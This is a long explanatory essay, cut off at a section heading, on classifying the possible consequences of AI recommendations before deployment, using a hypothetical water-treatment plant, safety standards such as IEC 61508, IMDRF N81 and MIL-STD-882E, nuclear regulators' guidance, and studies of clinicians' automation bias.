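# Classifying the consequences of AI recommendations before they may affect safety or physical processes

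## What is classified, and why before deployment

Consequence classification means sorting an AI system's outputs by what could happen if someone acted on a wrong one. It borrows from safety engineering, where engineers have long graded protective equipment by the harm it guards against. Classification matters wherever organisations use AI for advice about physical equipment, such as that in a water works or power station. One assistant may summarise logs, answer questions about a manual, propose a maintenance date and suggest a setpoint (the target value that a control system tries to hold). Most of this advice can do little damage, but some of it could make a town ill. Before the system goes live, someone has to decide which outputs may inform decisions that affect the physical process.

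A tool that only gives advice can still count as a safety-related system. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and plants safe. In an overview of that standard, IEC (2022) lists "information-based decision support tools where erroneous results affect safety" as typical safety-related systems, along with emergency shutdowns and railway signalling. This description is hard to apply because somebody has to work out which erroneous results affect safety.

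### A plant and four outputs

A hypothetical water-treatment plant supplies 60,000 people and disinfects river water with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach. All figures about the plant are assumed. A pump normally adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre but could add 20. Too little chlorine leaves pathogens alive, and too much makes the water harmful to drink.

Just after the dosing point, an analyser measures the chlorine. Its reading goes to the operator's screen and to the overdose shutdown, which automatically stops the pump when the reading passes a trip limit of 4 milligrams per litre. This plant has only one sensor for both, though a careful designer would give the shutdown its own. After the analyser, the water spends about two hours in a storage tank before it reaches the first customers.

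The plant has bought an assistant built on a large language model. It takes in sensor history, alarms, logs and manuals, and it displays text. So far it has no means of changing anything in the control system. Four of its outputs need a class (the circumstances in the table are assumed too):

| Output | Who receives it | Decision it feeds | Other evidence | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: summary of the shift log | Incoming operator | What to watch during the shift | Full log, talk with the outgoing operator | 15 minutes |
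| B: advice to postpone maintenance of the chlorine analyser | Maintenance planner | Whether calibration can wait four weeks | Recent readings, weekly hand samples | Several days |
| C: recommended hypochlorite dosing setpoint | Operator on duty | How much to dose for the next quarter of an hour | Flow, temperature, analyser reading | A few minutes |
| D: draft change to the trip limit of the overdose shutdown | Process engineer | Whether to raise the limit after false trips | Design file, trip history | Weeks |

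### Harm, hazard and risk

The basic vocabulary is older than AI. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. At the plant, the hypochlorite is a hazard, an overdose is a hazardous event, and the customers' illness is the harm.

Risk combines the severity of a harm with the probability that it occurs. That probability depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. An AI model's error rate is only one factor in whether a hazardous event happens, so it is not a measure of the probability of harm.

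These terms fit software awkwardly because software has no voltage or toxicity. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, addressed this problem in January 2025 in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, known as N81. N81 describes the typical hazard of software as information that is wrong, late, inappropriate or absent. This description also suits the plant, where a setpoint that never arrives can matter as much as a bad one. IMDRF's working notion of harm is too narrow for the plant, since it covers people's health and any loss of effectiveness but leaves out property and the environment, and a water plant can also damage its pumps or kill fish downstream.

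IEC defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment reacting correctly to the signals it receives. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?*, a page from a maker of automation equipment, gives the standard example of a motor that could overheat. A sensor that cuts the power before the motor overheats is functional safety, but heat-resistant insulation is not, though it may protect against exactly the same hazard. The plant's overdose shutdown is likewise functional safety, while a smaller pump that physically couldn't deliver a harmful dose would not be, even though it would protect the same customers.

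### From recommendation to action

A recommendation is information that someone could act on. A decision commits a person or an automatic controller to a course. An action changes the physical process, or leaves it alone when it needed changing. For output C, a figure of 2.6 appears on the screen, which harms nobody by itself. The operator then accepts the figure, and the pump speeds up.

Output B is harder to classify because it leads to an omission. A technician doesn't come, and the analyser drifts without any visible movement. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) describes a closely related hypothetical case, in which an operator uses AI to find out which maintenance on a nuclear plant's turbine it can cut. Less maintenance makes spurious turbine trips more likely, and each of these can trip the reactor,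 so the plant can end up relying on its safety systems more often than intended. The three regulators place the example among uses whose failure appears to have little or no direct effect on safety, to warn that this appearance can be misleading. The mechanism is plausible, and a reviewer who looked only at the recommendation would have seen only scheduling advice.

The class applies to the recommendation, but the reviewer has to judge its severity by what the resulting action or omission does to the plant.

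### Output type and context of use

Each recommendation is classified separately, even though classifying the model or product once would be simpler, because the same model writes the shift summary and drafts the new trip limit. A single class strict enough for the trip limit would require an engineering review of every shift summary, and operators would soon stop asking for summaries. If the class were lenient enough for summaries, a change to the shutdown would get only a cursory review.

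The workable unit to classify is the output type, meaning a kind of output with one stated use, together with its context of use. The context includes who receives the output, for which decision, with what other evidence and how much time. Those are the columns of the table above. If any of them changes, the class may change too. For example, a dosing setpoint can't hurt anybody when a trainee sees it in a simulator, but the same number from the same model could cause harm when it reaches a duty operator at night with a few minutes to judge it.

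IMDRF likewise treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. Context includes the user, the setting, when the output arrives in the task and the role it plays. However, IMDRF's unit of classification is a device whose manufacturer has written down an intended use. A general-purpose assistant has no single intended use, so the organisation that deploys it has to write one for each output type.

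This finer unit has drawbacks. The list of output types grows, and a language model can mix types in one text. Suppose a shift summary ends by saying that the analyser calibration can wait until next month. The summary (output A) now contains maintenance advice (output B), and the operator reading it may have no authority over maintenance and no hand samples to check the advice against. The plant can either restrict the format of summaries tightly enough to exclude such remarks, or classify summaries by the worst advice they might contain.

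### Consequence and error rate

Suppose output C is wrong once in 10,000 times. The assistant produces a setpoint every fifteen minutes, or 35,040 a year, so three or four a year would be wrong. The pump can deliver 20 milligrams per litre however rare errors are, so the error rate doesn't affect how bad each wrong setpoint could be, and an extremely accurate output can still belong in the top class.

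Safety engineers routinely separate how severe an accident is from how often it happens. In an example from IEC, an accident would kill one person about once every ten years. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lengthens the interval to about 800 years, but the severity is still one death.

Accuracy still matters a great deal, because it affects whether the plant should use the assistant's output at all and how much risk remains if it does. But before deployment, nobody has a field record of the assistant's errors at this plant. Engineers can already check the size of the pump, the volume of the tank and the toxicity of the chemical, so consequence is the part of the risk they can settle in advance.

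There is also some evidence that many control system failures originate before the equipment enters service. IEC reproduces figures from a UK Health and Safety Executive study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%, which together account for roughly two thirds. The sample is small and covers control systems rather than advisory AI. Still, the largest share of incidents came from the specification, the document that sets out what a system must do, and it should also state what each AI output may influence.

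### Grading before counting the controls

Two recommendations in N81 directly concern how to classify. They have limited formal force because IMDRF describes the document's content as neither regulation nor guidance. Even so, in the forum's September 2026 status list (IMDRF, 2026), six member regulators, including those of the United States, the European Union and Japan, report that they have implemented N81, six report partial implementation, and two have not implemented it.

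One recommendation is to categorise risk before any controls are added, rather than the residual risk that remains once they are in place. IMDRF's *Medical Device Software Considerations for Device and Risk Characterization* (2024), the draft of N81, did not include this in its passage on categories. In its *IMDRF SaMD WG Comment Form* (2024), the European pharmaceutical industry federation EFPIA asked IMDRF to make explicit that classification rests on risk before controls, so that readers would not confuse it with residual risk. The final version of N81 makes this explicit.

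The rule prevents circular reasoning. A class determines how much control an output needs, so if the controls have already lowered the class, it can no longer justify keeping them. Suppose a reviewer at the plant gives output C a low class because the overdose shutdown would catch any bad setpoint. Six months later, the engineer accepts output D and raises the trip limit. The low class is then no longer justified, even though output C has not changed.

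Controls also fail more readily than designs do. ISO/IEC put inherently safe design ahead of guards and protective devices because built-in measures tend to stay effective, while even well-designed guards can fail or people can defeat them. This suggests that a classification at the plant can rely on the pump's maximum output, which is part of the design, but not on the shutdown, which is a safeguard.

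An obvious objection is that this overstates the risk, since a plant with an excellent shutdown system and a plant with none would get the same class for the same dosing advice. Practice in the medical field also varies on whether to count such safeguards. IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical device software, sorts software into three safety classes, and risk controls outside the software can lower the class, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers.

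The objection is correct that the two plants run different risks. But the class states how much protection the output needs, and the better plant already has some of that protection. That plant gets credit for it later, when the organisation decides what the output may do. Lowering the class itself is easier to defend for a manufacturer who controls the surrounding hardware and must reassess when it changes. It is a poor fit for an assistant whose own advice can alter the safeguards. A practical concern remains that if too many outputs land in the top class, reviewers will stop treating it as special.

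### Assuming that the software fails

The other recommendation, from IMDRF, is that when people estimate software risk, it "can be helpful" to set the probability of software failure to 1 and then, if possible, estimate the remaining factors. The reason is that experts have no broadly accepted method for estimating the probability of software failure. The mild wording was already in the draft.

A pump seal wears out, and records from a few hundred seals give a usable failure rate. Software doesn't wear out; its faults are present from the first day and cause a failure whenever the triggering input occurs. Its failure rate is therefore the rate of those inputs, which nobody has measured. BSI's *Medical device software*, the British edition of an IEC technical report, concludes that analysts should look for ways software could create a hazardous situation, and should mostly judge the resulting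 risks on severity alone.

A developer can count an AI model's errors by running it on 10,000 test cases, which may make them easier to count than software bugs. The count is useful, but it holds only for inputs that resemble the test cases. If those cases came from two dry years, they contain little data on the river in flood, when the dosing decision is hardest.

The arithmetic behind the rule is a product of three terms:

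P(harm) = P(software failure) × P(hazardous situation, given the failure) × P(harm, given the hazardous situation)

Only the first term becomes 1. The result can still look absurd, and Cambridge Network's *Will my medical device software fail?* reports "wide-spread concern" among manufacturers about the assumption. The Johner Institute gives the example of software that displays the wrong medication. If we assume that staff miss the error one time in five and that one patient in ten then suffers serious harm, certain failure gives a probability of harm of 1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% per use, which no regulator would accept. Johner adds that a single test with the right output refutes the assumption. For new software that a competent team has built and thoroughly tested, it proposes a failure probability of at most 1 in 100 per use case, which would reduce the 2% to at most 0.02%.

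The criticism is sound for a single use but looks weaker over a year of operation. If each setpoint counts as one use, Johner's ceiling of 1 in 100 would allow about one wrong setpoint a day at the plant. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one wrong setpoint among the year's 35,040 is 1 − 0.9999^35,040, or about 97%, if errors occur independently. A probability of 1 is therefore close to a realistic estimate for an output that recurs this often.

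By Johner's account, the 2006 edition of IEC 62304 told manufacturers to assume a failure probability of 100%, and many readers applied that figure to their whole risk analysis. The 2015 amendment kept the assumption only for determining the software's safety class. IMDRF's suggestion is broader, because it appears in the passage on estimating risk, but classification needs only the narrow version, in which the assessor supposes that the output is wrong, late or missing and asks what the plant would then allow to happen. The later judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable should use the best available failure estimate.

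## How a recommendation reaches a physical process

To assess what a wrong AI output could do in a plant, an assessor needs to know how it gets from the screen to equipment such as a pump. A wrong number may have to get past an operator, a controller limit and a shutdown system, or it may go straight to the pump's motor. The route also determines how long people have to notice the error.

### From the screen to the pump

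Plain information has the weakest influence. Suppose the assistant displays "chlorine stable overnight" and recommends nothing. If this is wrong, it can harm customers only if the operator believes it and therefore leaves something undone, such as opening the trend that shows the chlorine falling. An attentive operator could still catch the error, helped by the alarms and displays that the assistant didn't produce. These safeguards give customers good protection as long as the operator still checks the other displays, but the operator may check them less because people ask for summaries to reduce how much they read.

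In the system as the plant bought it, output C is advice that an operator enters by hand. The assistant shows 2.6 milligrams per litre. The operator compares this with the flow, the temperature and the analyser reading, then types it in. The controller accepts any value inside its entry limits and adjusts the pump. The remaining safeguards after the controller are the overdose shutdown and the two hours in the storage tank.

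Each of these barriers works only against some errors. If the assistant recommends 20, the shutdown stops the pump. If it recommends 3.9, the shutdown does nothing, because the reading stays under the trip limit of 4. The shutdown also does nothing if the assistant recommends 0.2. Assuming the plant has no automatic trip for low chlorine, only the operator can then keep badly disinfected water from reaching the town.

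The barriers also depend on the same instrument. Suppose the chlorine analyser drifts and reads too low. The assistant uses the analyser's history, so it recommends more chlorine. The operator checks the recommendation against the analyser, sees a low reading and agrees. The shutdown uses the same reading and doesn't trip. The fault goes undetected until somebody takes the weekly hand sample.

On the next route, the plant connects the assistant to the control system, and software writes a new setpoint every fifteen minutes unless the operator overrides it. An ordinary controller still runs the pump, but a wrong setpoint no longer needs a person to enter it and can take effect unless someone stops it.

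A fixed limit outside the AI can replace part of the lost check. The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) suggest using conventional systems to limit an AI component's output, so that trust can rest on the surrounding architecture. At the plant, the controller might reject any setpoint below 1.5 or above 3.0 (assumed figures). That would block both the 0.2 and the 20, but not a setpoint of 1.5 written by the assistant when the river is in flood and the water needs 3.0.

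Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for ONR, calls such hard limits "guards" and distinguishes them from "monitors", which are conventional components that verify the AI's decisions. A monitor at the plant could estimate the dose from flow and temperature and reject a setpoint too far from the estimate. It would catch some of the errors that a guard lets through, but a monitor good enough to catch them all could set the dose without the AI.

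Under direct control, the AI sets the pump speed itself, second by second. Nobody can check each setting at that pace, so the remaining safeguards are the pump's maximum output, the shutdown and the two hours in the tank.

Adelard ranks the risk of these arrangements as low for informative and advisory systems, medium for limited control and high for full autonomy, but warns that an advisory system could still pose a high risk if it misled operators about critical plant operations. The ranking describes how much the software can do without a person, so it does not capture harm that depends on the subject of the advice.

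### The slow route

Outputs B and D do not directly control the pump. The assistant drafts a higher trip limit, an engineer reviews the draft, a manager approves the change and a technician enters the new value. The change then has no effect, perhaps for years, until an overdose occurs and the shutdown acts too late.

More people handle this output before it takes effect than handle output C, and they have weeks instead of minutes. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) notes that many proposed nuclear applications concern design and maintenance, where it may be more feasible to verify the output. The extra time is an advantage if somebody uses it. However, errors also last longer. The assistant replaces a bad setpoint after fifteen minutes, but a bad trip limit stays in place until someone looks at it again. Nothing in the plant's operation shows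 that the limit is wrong, and the plant may even seem to run better because the false trips have stopped.

An AI's mistake can also reach a physical process through a written procedure. If the assistant drafts the response to a chlorine leak and puts two steps in the wrong order, every shift learns the wrong order, and the mistake is discovered during a leak. The three nuclear regulators warn of common-cause failure when several reactor sites use the same AI system. Similarly, a maintenance assistant serving ten waterworks could postpone the same job at all ten.

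The route through training data is harder to see because nobody has to approve anything. Suppose a shift summary omits a short dip in chlorine. If the assistant later reads old summaries as plant history, its next setpoint will not take the dip into account. If the vendor also trains a new version on setpoints that operators accepted, those they accepted carelessly become examples of good dosing. A plant can guard against this by keeping AI-written records out of the data, or at least labelling them, and by testing each new version on measurements that no assistant has handled. Adelard lists fine-tuning on operating experience, and the claims it can support, among the topics that still need research.

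### Grading software by the control it has

Weapons engineers met the problem of influence well before language models. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, shares IMDRF's doubts about estimating the probability of software failure. It therefore grades software by the severity of the possible mishap and by how much control the software has. There are five software control categories, and two of them have separate definitions for software that commands hardware and software that informs people:

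| Category | Software that commands hardware | Software that informs people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls potentially safety-significant hardware, with no possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention to prevent a mishap | (none) |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to detect the problem and intervene | Displays safety-significant information on which an operator must immediately carry out a predetermined action; a failure or delay allows the mishap |
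| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that another control entity has to complete; redundant, independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition | Generates safety-critical information for critical decisions; several redundant, independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition |
| 4. Influential | (none) | Generates safety-related information that an operator uses for decisions, without requiring operator action to avoid a mishap |
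| 5. No safety impact | Has no command or control authority over safety-significant hardware | Provides and transports no safety-significant or time-sensitive information |

The Department combines the category and severity into an index that determines how much analysis and testing the software needs. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, 2018) assigns this index to each software function separately, which is consistent with classifying the plant's output types one by one.

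Two of the plant's possible arrangements are easy to classify. An AI that drives the pump directly is autonomous, or semi-autonomous if an independent shutdown can act in time. Software that writes the setpoint is also semi-autonomous if such a shutdown can act in time.

Output C, the dosing recommendation that the operator types in by hand, is harder to classify. The definition of "Influential" suits a display that reports on a hazard, whereas a dosing recommendation can create the hazard when somebody follows it. A vendor would probably still choose "Influential", and Output C literally meets the definition, because an operator who ignores the assistant avoids the mishap by doing nothing.

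Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, reads the influential category more strictly, requiring that a software failure cause no mishap and that the severity be at most marginal. Output C does not meet these conditions. It generates safety-critical information for critical decisions, as in the redundant fault tolerant category, but that category also requires several independent mechanisms against each hazardous condition. The plant has only one shutdown, which shares its analyser with the operator's screen. Output C is therefore classed as semi-autonomous, even though it cannot act by itself. That definition also fits imperfectly, because choosing a dose is not a "predetermined action".

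Smith, a consultant who presented this as his own view, also offers a numerical check. He assumes that the software always fails and asks what else must go wrong for a mishap to occur. If nothing else must, the software is autonomous. If the probability of a mishap, given that the software has failed, is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 million, the software is probably semi-autonomous. If the probability is lower than that, the software is redundant fault tolerant. He uses nominal failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 for an operator and 1 in 10,000 for a piece of hardware.

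A recommended overdose reaches the process at the plant only if the operator accepts it and the shutdown fails, which has a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. If the shutdown fails because the analyser does, the same fault also misleads the operator, and the probability rises to about 1 in 10,000. For an underdose, only the operator has to fail, so the probability is 1 in 1,000, on the edge of the range where Smith can't tell semi-autonomous from autonomous. The absolute values mean little because Smith assumed the inputs, but the comparison is still useful because it shows that the same output has much weaker safeguards when the recommended dose is too low than when it is too high.

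The shift summary (output A) belongs in the "influential" category. It can't count as having no safety impact, because a water works' shift log contains safety-related information. Read literally, the definitions also classify the maintenance advice and the draft trip limit as influential, which seems too lenient for text that can disable a shutdown. The categories describe what software commands or displays while a system runs, but these two outputs can compromise the system before it runs.

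The categories also give credit for safeguards, which conflicts with grading before counting the controls. A plant that uses them anyway should record which safeguards each category relied on, so that a change such as output D prompts a review of the category. Programmes also have an incentive to choose a lower category, which Smith notes can save money by reducing the required analysis. He recommends earning the lower category by adding hardware controls or operator verification, but accepts that this isn't always feasible.

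MIL-STD-882E, as amended by Change 1, remains the edition to use. Change 1 is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), dated 27 September, which a standards catalogue lists as the most current version. The table above follows the 2012 text. In a 2024 briefing, DeLuca reports that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and that the Air Force would prepare a MIL-STD-882F if the reviewers recommended it and the responsible body approved.

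### Tools that engineers use offline

A compiler can put a fault into a shutdown system without being connected to it. Functional safety standards therefore have rules for offline tools, meaning software that engineers use during development but that doesn't run in the safety system. These rules suit the slow route better than the military categories do.

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general functional safety standard, works with three tool classes:

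- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the safety system's executable code or data. A text editor is a typical example.
- T2 tools support testing or verification. An error in a static analyser, for instance, can leave a defect undiscovered but can't create one.
- T3 tools produce output that can contribute to the executable code or data, as a compiler does.

Developers have to assess how far they rely on T2 and T3 tools and how those tools could fail. For a T3 tool, they also need evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation.

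ISO 26262-8, part of the functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates a tool's potential impact separately from the chance of preventing or catching its malfunctions. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction can't introduce an error into a safety-related item or fail to detect one there, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if there is high confidence that the development process will prevent or catch the malfunction, TD2 if confidence is medium, and TD3 if it is lower. Only a TI2 tool rated TD2 or TD3 needs qualification, and TD3 requires the most confidence in the tool.

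An assistant that drafts control code for the shutdown is a T3 tool, the most demanding class. An assistant that drafts a new trip limit is also T3, because IEC's definition includes data and the shutdown uses the limit as data. Output D therefore belongs in this class, although it earlier appeared to be only influential.

Language models fit badly with the requirement for evidence of conformity. Engineers can test a compiler against its language definition, but a model that turns "write the trip logic" into code has no comparable specification. The plant can hardly qualify such a tool and has to rely on checking its output, which in ISO's terms means justifying TD1. This is realistic if an engineer who understands the process reviews every line and someone else writes the tests. If the model also writes the tests, the same mistake about the trip logic may appear in both the code and the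 tests, and the tests will pass. Adelard's *Characterisation* identifies generative AI that both writes and tests software as a particular concern. It also predicts that off-the-shelf products will contain more and more code from language models, so a plant may receive such code without asking for it.

AI that drafts a safety analysis is harder to classify, but ISO's impact question puts it in TI2. If the assistant overlooks the hazard of low chlorine, nobody specifies a trip for it, and the finished plant has a gap that the tool introduced or failed to detect. IEC 61508-3 is less clear. Read literally, it could put the assistant in T1 with text editors, because a hazard list isn't executable, but the assistant could also belong in T3, because hazards lead to requirements and requirements lead to code. Detection is also weak, because a reviewer can check the hazards on the page more easily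 than notice a missing one. Specification errors were the largest group in the UK incident study, which is a further reason not to treat the assistant like a text editor. A sensible precaution is to have engineers make their own hazard list before they see the assistant's, and then compare the two.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say that an AI tool's safety classification should take into account whether the tool can introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether someone can verify its output by other means.

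### The nuclear regulators' four regions

The same 2024 paper charts AI systems by how significant a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. The regulators present this as principles, not requirements or guidance, and do not claim that the chart can quantify risk.

| | AI assists or augments human decisions | AI decides, under supervision or with little human intervention |
|---|---|---|
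| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: people can verify the output before anyone acts on it, as with aids to designing or maintaining safety systems | Region 4: verification may be impossible in reasonable time, as with AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |
| **Failure has minimal or no direct effect** | Region 1: greater flexibility in deployment | Region 2: less time to respond, and more need to keep the model from degrading |

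In region 3, an unnoticed error can still do serious harm, so the regulators want a robust verification process for every output. No such process is available in region 4, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust systems have to contain its failures.

The distinction between outputs that people can and can't verify in time is the most useful part of the chart for an advisory assistant. The regulators tie this distinction to autonomy, but people can have the final decision on an output and still lack the time to verify it. Output C is on the left of the chart because the operator decides on every setpoint it proposes. But the assistant proposes one every fifteen minutes, or 32 in an eight-hour shift. If a proper check takes two minutes (an assumed figure), the operator spends 64 minutes of the shift checking setpoints, and also has alarms to answer. On a busy night the operator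 stops checking properly, and output C then behaves like a region 4 system even though a person still decides on each setpoint. The draft trip limit belongs in region 3 because people have weeks to review it.

### The turbine example

The regulators' example of AI advice on turbine maintenance starts in the lower half of the chart. A turbine turns steam into electricity, and it isn't one of the systems that keep a reactor safe. But dropping maintenance on the AI's advice leads to spurious turbine trips. Some of these trip the reactor, and each reactor trip places a demand on the protection system.

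The regulators give no numbers, but invented ones show the effect. Suppose turbine faults used to trip the reactor once every two years and now do so twice a year, and that the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. Then:

frequency of unprotected events = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

Before the change this is 0.5 × 1/10,000, or once in 20,000 years. Afterwards it is 2 × 1/10,000, or once in 5,000 years. The risk has quadrupled although nobody touched the protection system and it is exactly as reliable as before. (A real plant would have further layers of defence, so an unprotected event here is still some way from an accident.)

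This problem can arise even if the AI was right that the jobs it cut cost the turbine's owner more than they saved. An accuracy test on turbine data wouldn't find it, because the harm comes from an effect that the AI system was never set up to assess.

Output B affects the other factor in the formula. Postponing the calibration of the chlorine analyser makes the shutdown less likely to respond to an overdose, though it doesn't by itself make overdoses more frequent. Because the analyser is part of a safety system, output B falls in region 3 under the regulators' description, even though it reads like scheduling.

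Adelard's *Route Map*, which builds on the four regions, nevertheless lists predictions for preventive maintenance as an example of minimal safety risk. The two documents can be reconciled because Adelard has in mind predictions that lead people to replace parts proactively, whereas the turbine advice led them to do less maintenance. Needless servicing mostly wastes money, though it can introduce faults, while a wrongly cancelled service removes protection. For its minimal-risk group, Adelard also requires an argument that AI failures won't interfere with safety functions or put undue stress on the safety system, and the turbine advice would not meet that condition. An organisation listing its output types would therefore benefit from separating "advice to bring maintenance forward" from "advice to postpone maintenance".

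### What the regulators have published since

The three regulators considered a second joint paper. Their slides for a briefing at the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024) mention digital twins, robotics, remote operation and security as possible subjects. But most of the later work has come from them separately or in larger groups.

In October 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a review covering its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The NRC found its existing framework generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification. It is also working with French and German organisations on language processing for nuclear oversight, such as sorting event reports. Experts still make the final judgement.

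The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes an international trial that all three regulators supported. Participants examined a hypothetical AI system that detects anomalies in live plant data. They concluded that explainable AI isn't enough where the safety implications are high, and that defence in depth (several independent layers of protection) remains the foundation. This counts against a common sales argument for advisory AI, that an operator can judge a recommendation because the system explains it.

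*Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from the British regulator ONR, describes two proposed uses of AI to interpret camera images, which ONR examined with industry. ONR found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing regulation, though it says the report is not a formal regulatory position. Both uses rely on supervised machine learning, so the finding applies only loosely to a language model that writes advice.

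Adelard's work for ONR also grades how easily others can detect the AI's failures, which the four regions do not. A failure with a minor impact on safety functions rates low if a monitor or a person would spot it and medium if they wouldn't. A failure with a significant impact rates medium if they would spot it and high if they wouldn't. Adelard counts "plausible but wrong" outputs as undetectable failures, and a language model's bad advice will often be of that kind. An operator will see that a setpoint of 26 is absurd, but may miss the error in a setpoint of 1.5 on the day of the flood because it looks like any other.

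These schemes are still based largely on engineering judgement. ONR reports only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly to support safety-related functions, so there is little operating experience to test the schemes against.

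## When a human check may lower the class

The usual argument for a low class is that the assistant only advises and a person decides. At the water plant, a vendor could say this about the dosing setpoint (output C), since nothing changes at the pump until the operator types a number in. The argument works if four premises hold:

- The person has evidence that doesn't come from the assistant.
- The person has enough time to weigh it.
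- The person could judge the matter without the assistant.
- People in this position do, in practice, reject wrong advice.

If all four conditions hold, a wrong output seldom determines what happens next, so its influence is weak. The human check doesn't change how severe the consequences could be, so it can lower the class only by weakening the output's influence.

Lowering the class because of a human check is defensible, although it looks like a breach of the rule that grading comes before counting the controls. The class already describes the context of use, which includes the recipient, the other evidence and the time available. But anyone can write "an operator decides" on a form, so claims about these three things need testing.

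Most of the recent tests come from medicine rather than plant operation. Researchers have repeatedly given doctors wrong advice on purpose and counted how often they followed it. They call the tendency to follow such advice automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid didn't flag. A plant operator would make the first kind of error by accepting a bad setpoint, and the second by overlooking falling chlorine because the shift summary left it out.

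### Whether the evidence is independent

The plant's operator checks output C against the same analyser that the assistant reads, so if the analyser drifts, both get the same wrong reading. Another difficulty is that language models give reasons with their advice, and the reader may count those reasons as evidence.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology, who made 736 decisions on multiple-choice questions. Each physician answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after the advice, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

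The results were worse when the physician started out right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when at least one did. Nobody randomised how convincing the citations looked, so a physician who was already wavering may have read them more generously. Still, the difference is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that citations can weaken the human check they are meant to support.

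Explanations don't reliably solve this. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. At the plant, the operator can easily check an explanation that refers them to the flow meter, but not one that compares today's river with last April's.

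People can also have good evidence and fail to use it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients, half of whom an AI had labelled highly sensitive to a drug and half barely sensitive. The labels were wrong, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each result immediately. Even so, the 105 physicians in the final sample gave the drug to 89% of the "sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness out of 100 at 69.5 for the "sensitive" group and 51 for the other, when the right answer for both was 50. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice.

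The task was artificial, since the label was the only information about each patient and following it at first was sensible. But learning from outcomes is also difficult with output C. An operator who follows every recommended dose never sees what a different dose would have done, so months of good results are weak evidence that the recommendations were right.

### Whether there is time

Output C already does badly on the nuclear regulators' question of whether people can verify an output in time, because it arrives 32 times a shift.

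It is not clear how much haste matters. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with AI support. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the experts accepted more than 7% of its wrong advice. Time pressure left the 7% rate roughly unchanged but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. These figures are descriptive and come from a reduced sample.

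Advice can also take up time. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks but took longer. An organisation that buys an assistant to save its operators time should be careful about assuming they will spend the saved time checking.

### Whether skill protects people

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage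 points after adjustment.

That average includes the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each affected case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the advice, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

Professional experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

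### How often people reject wrong advice

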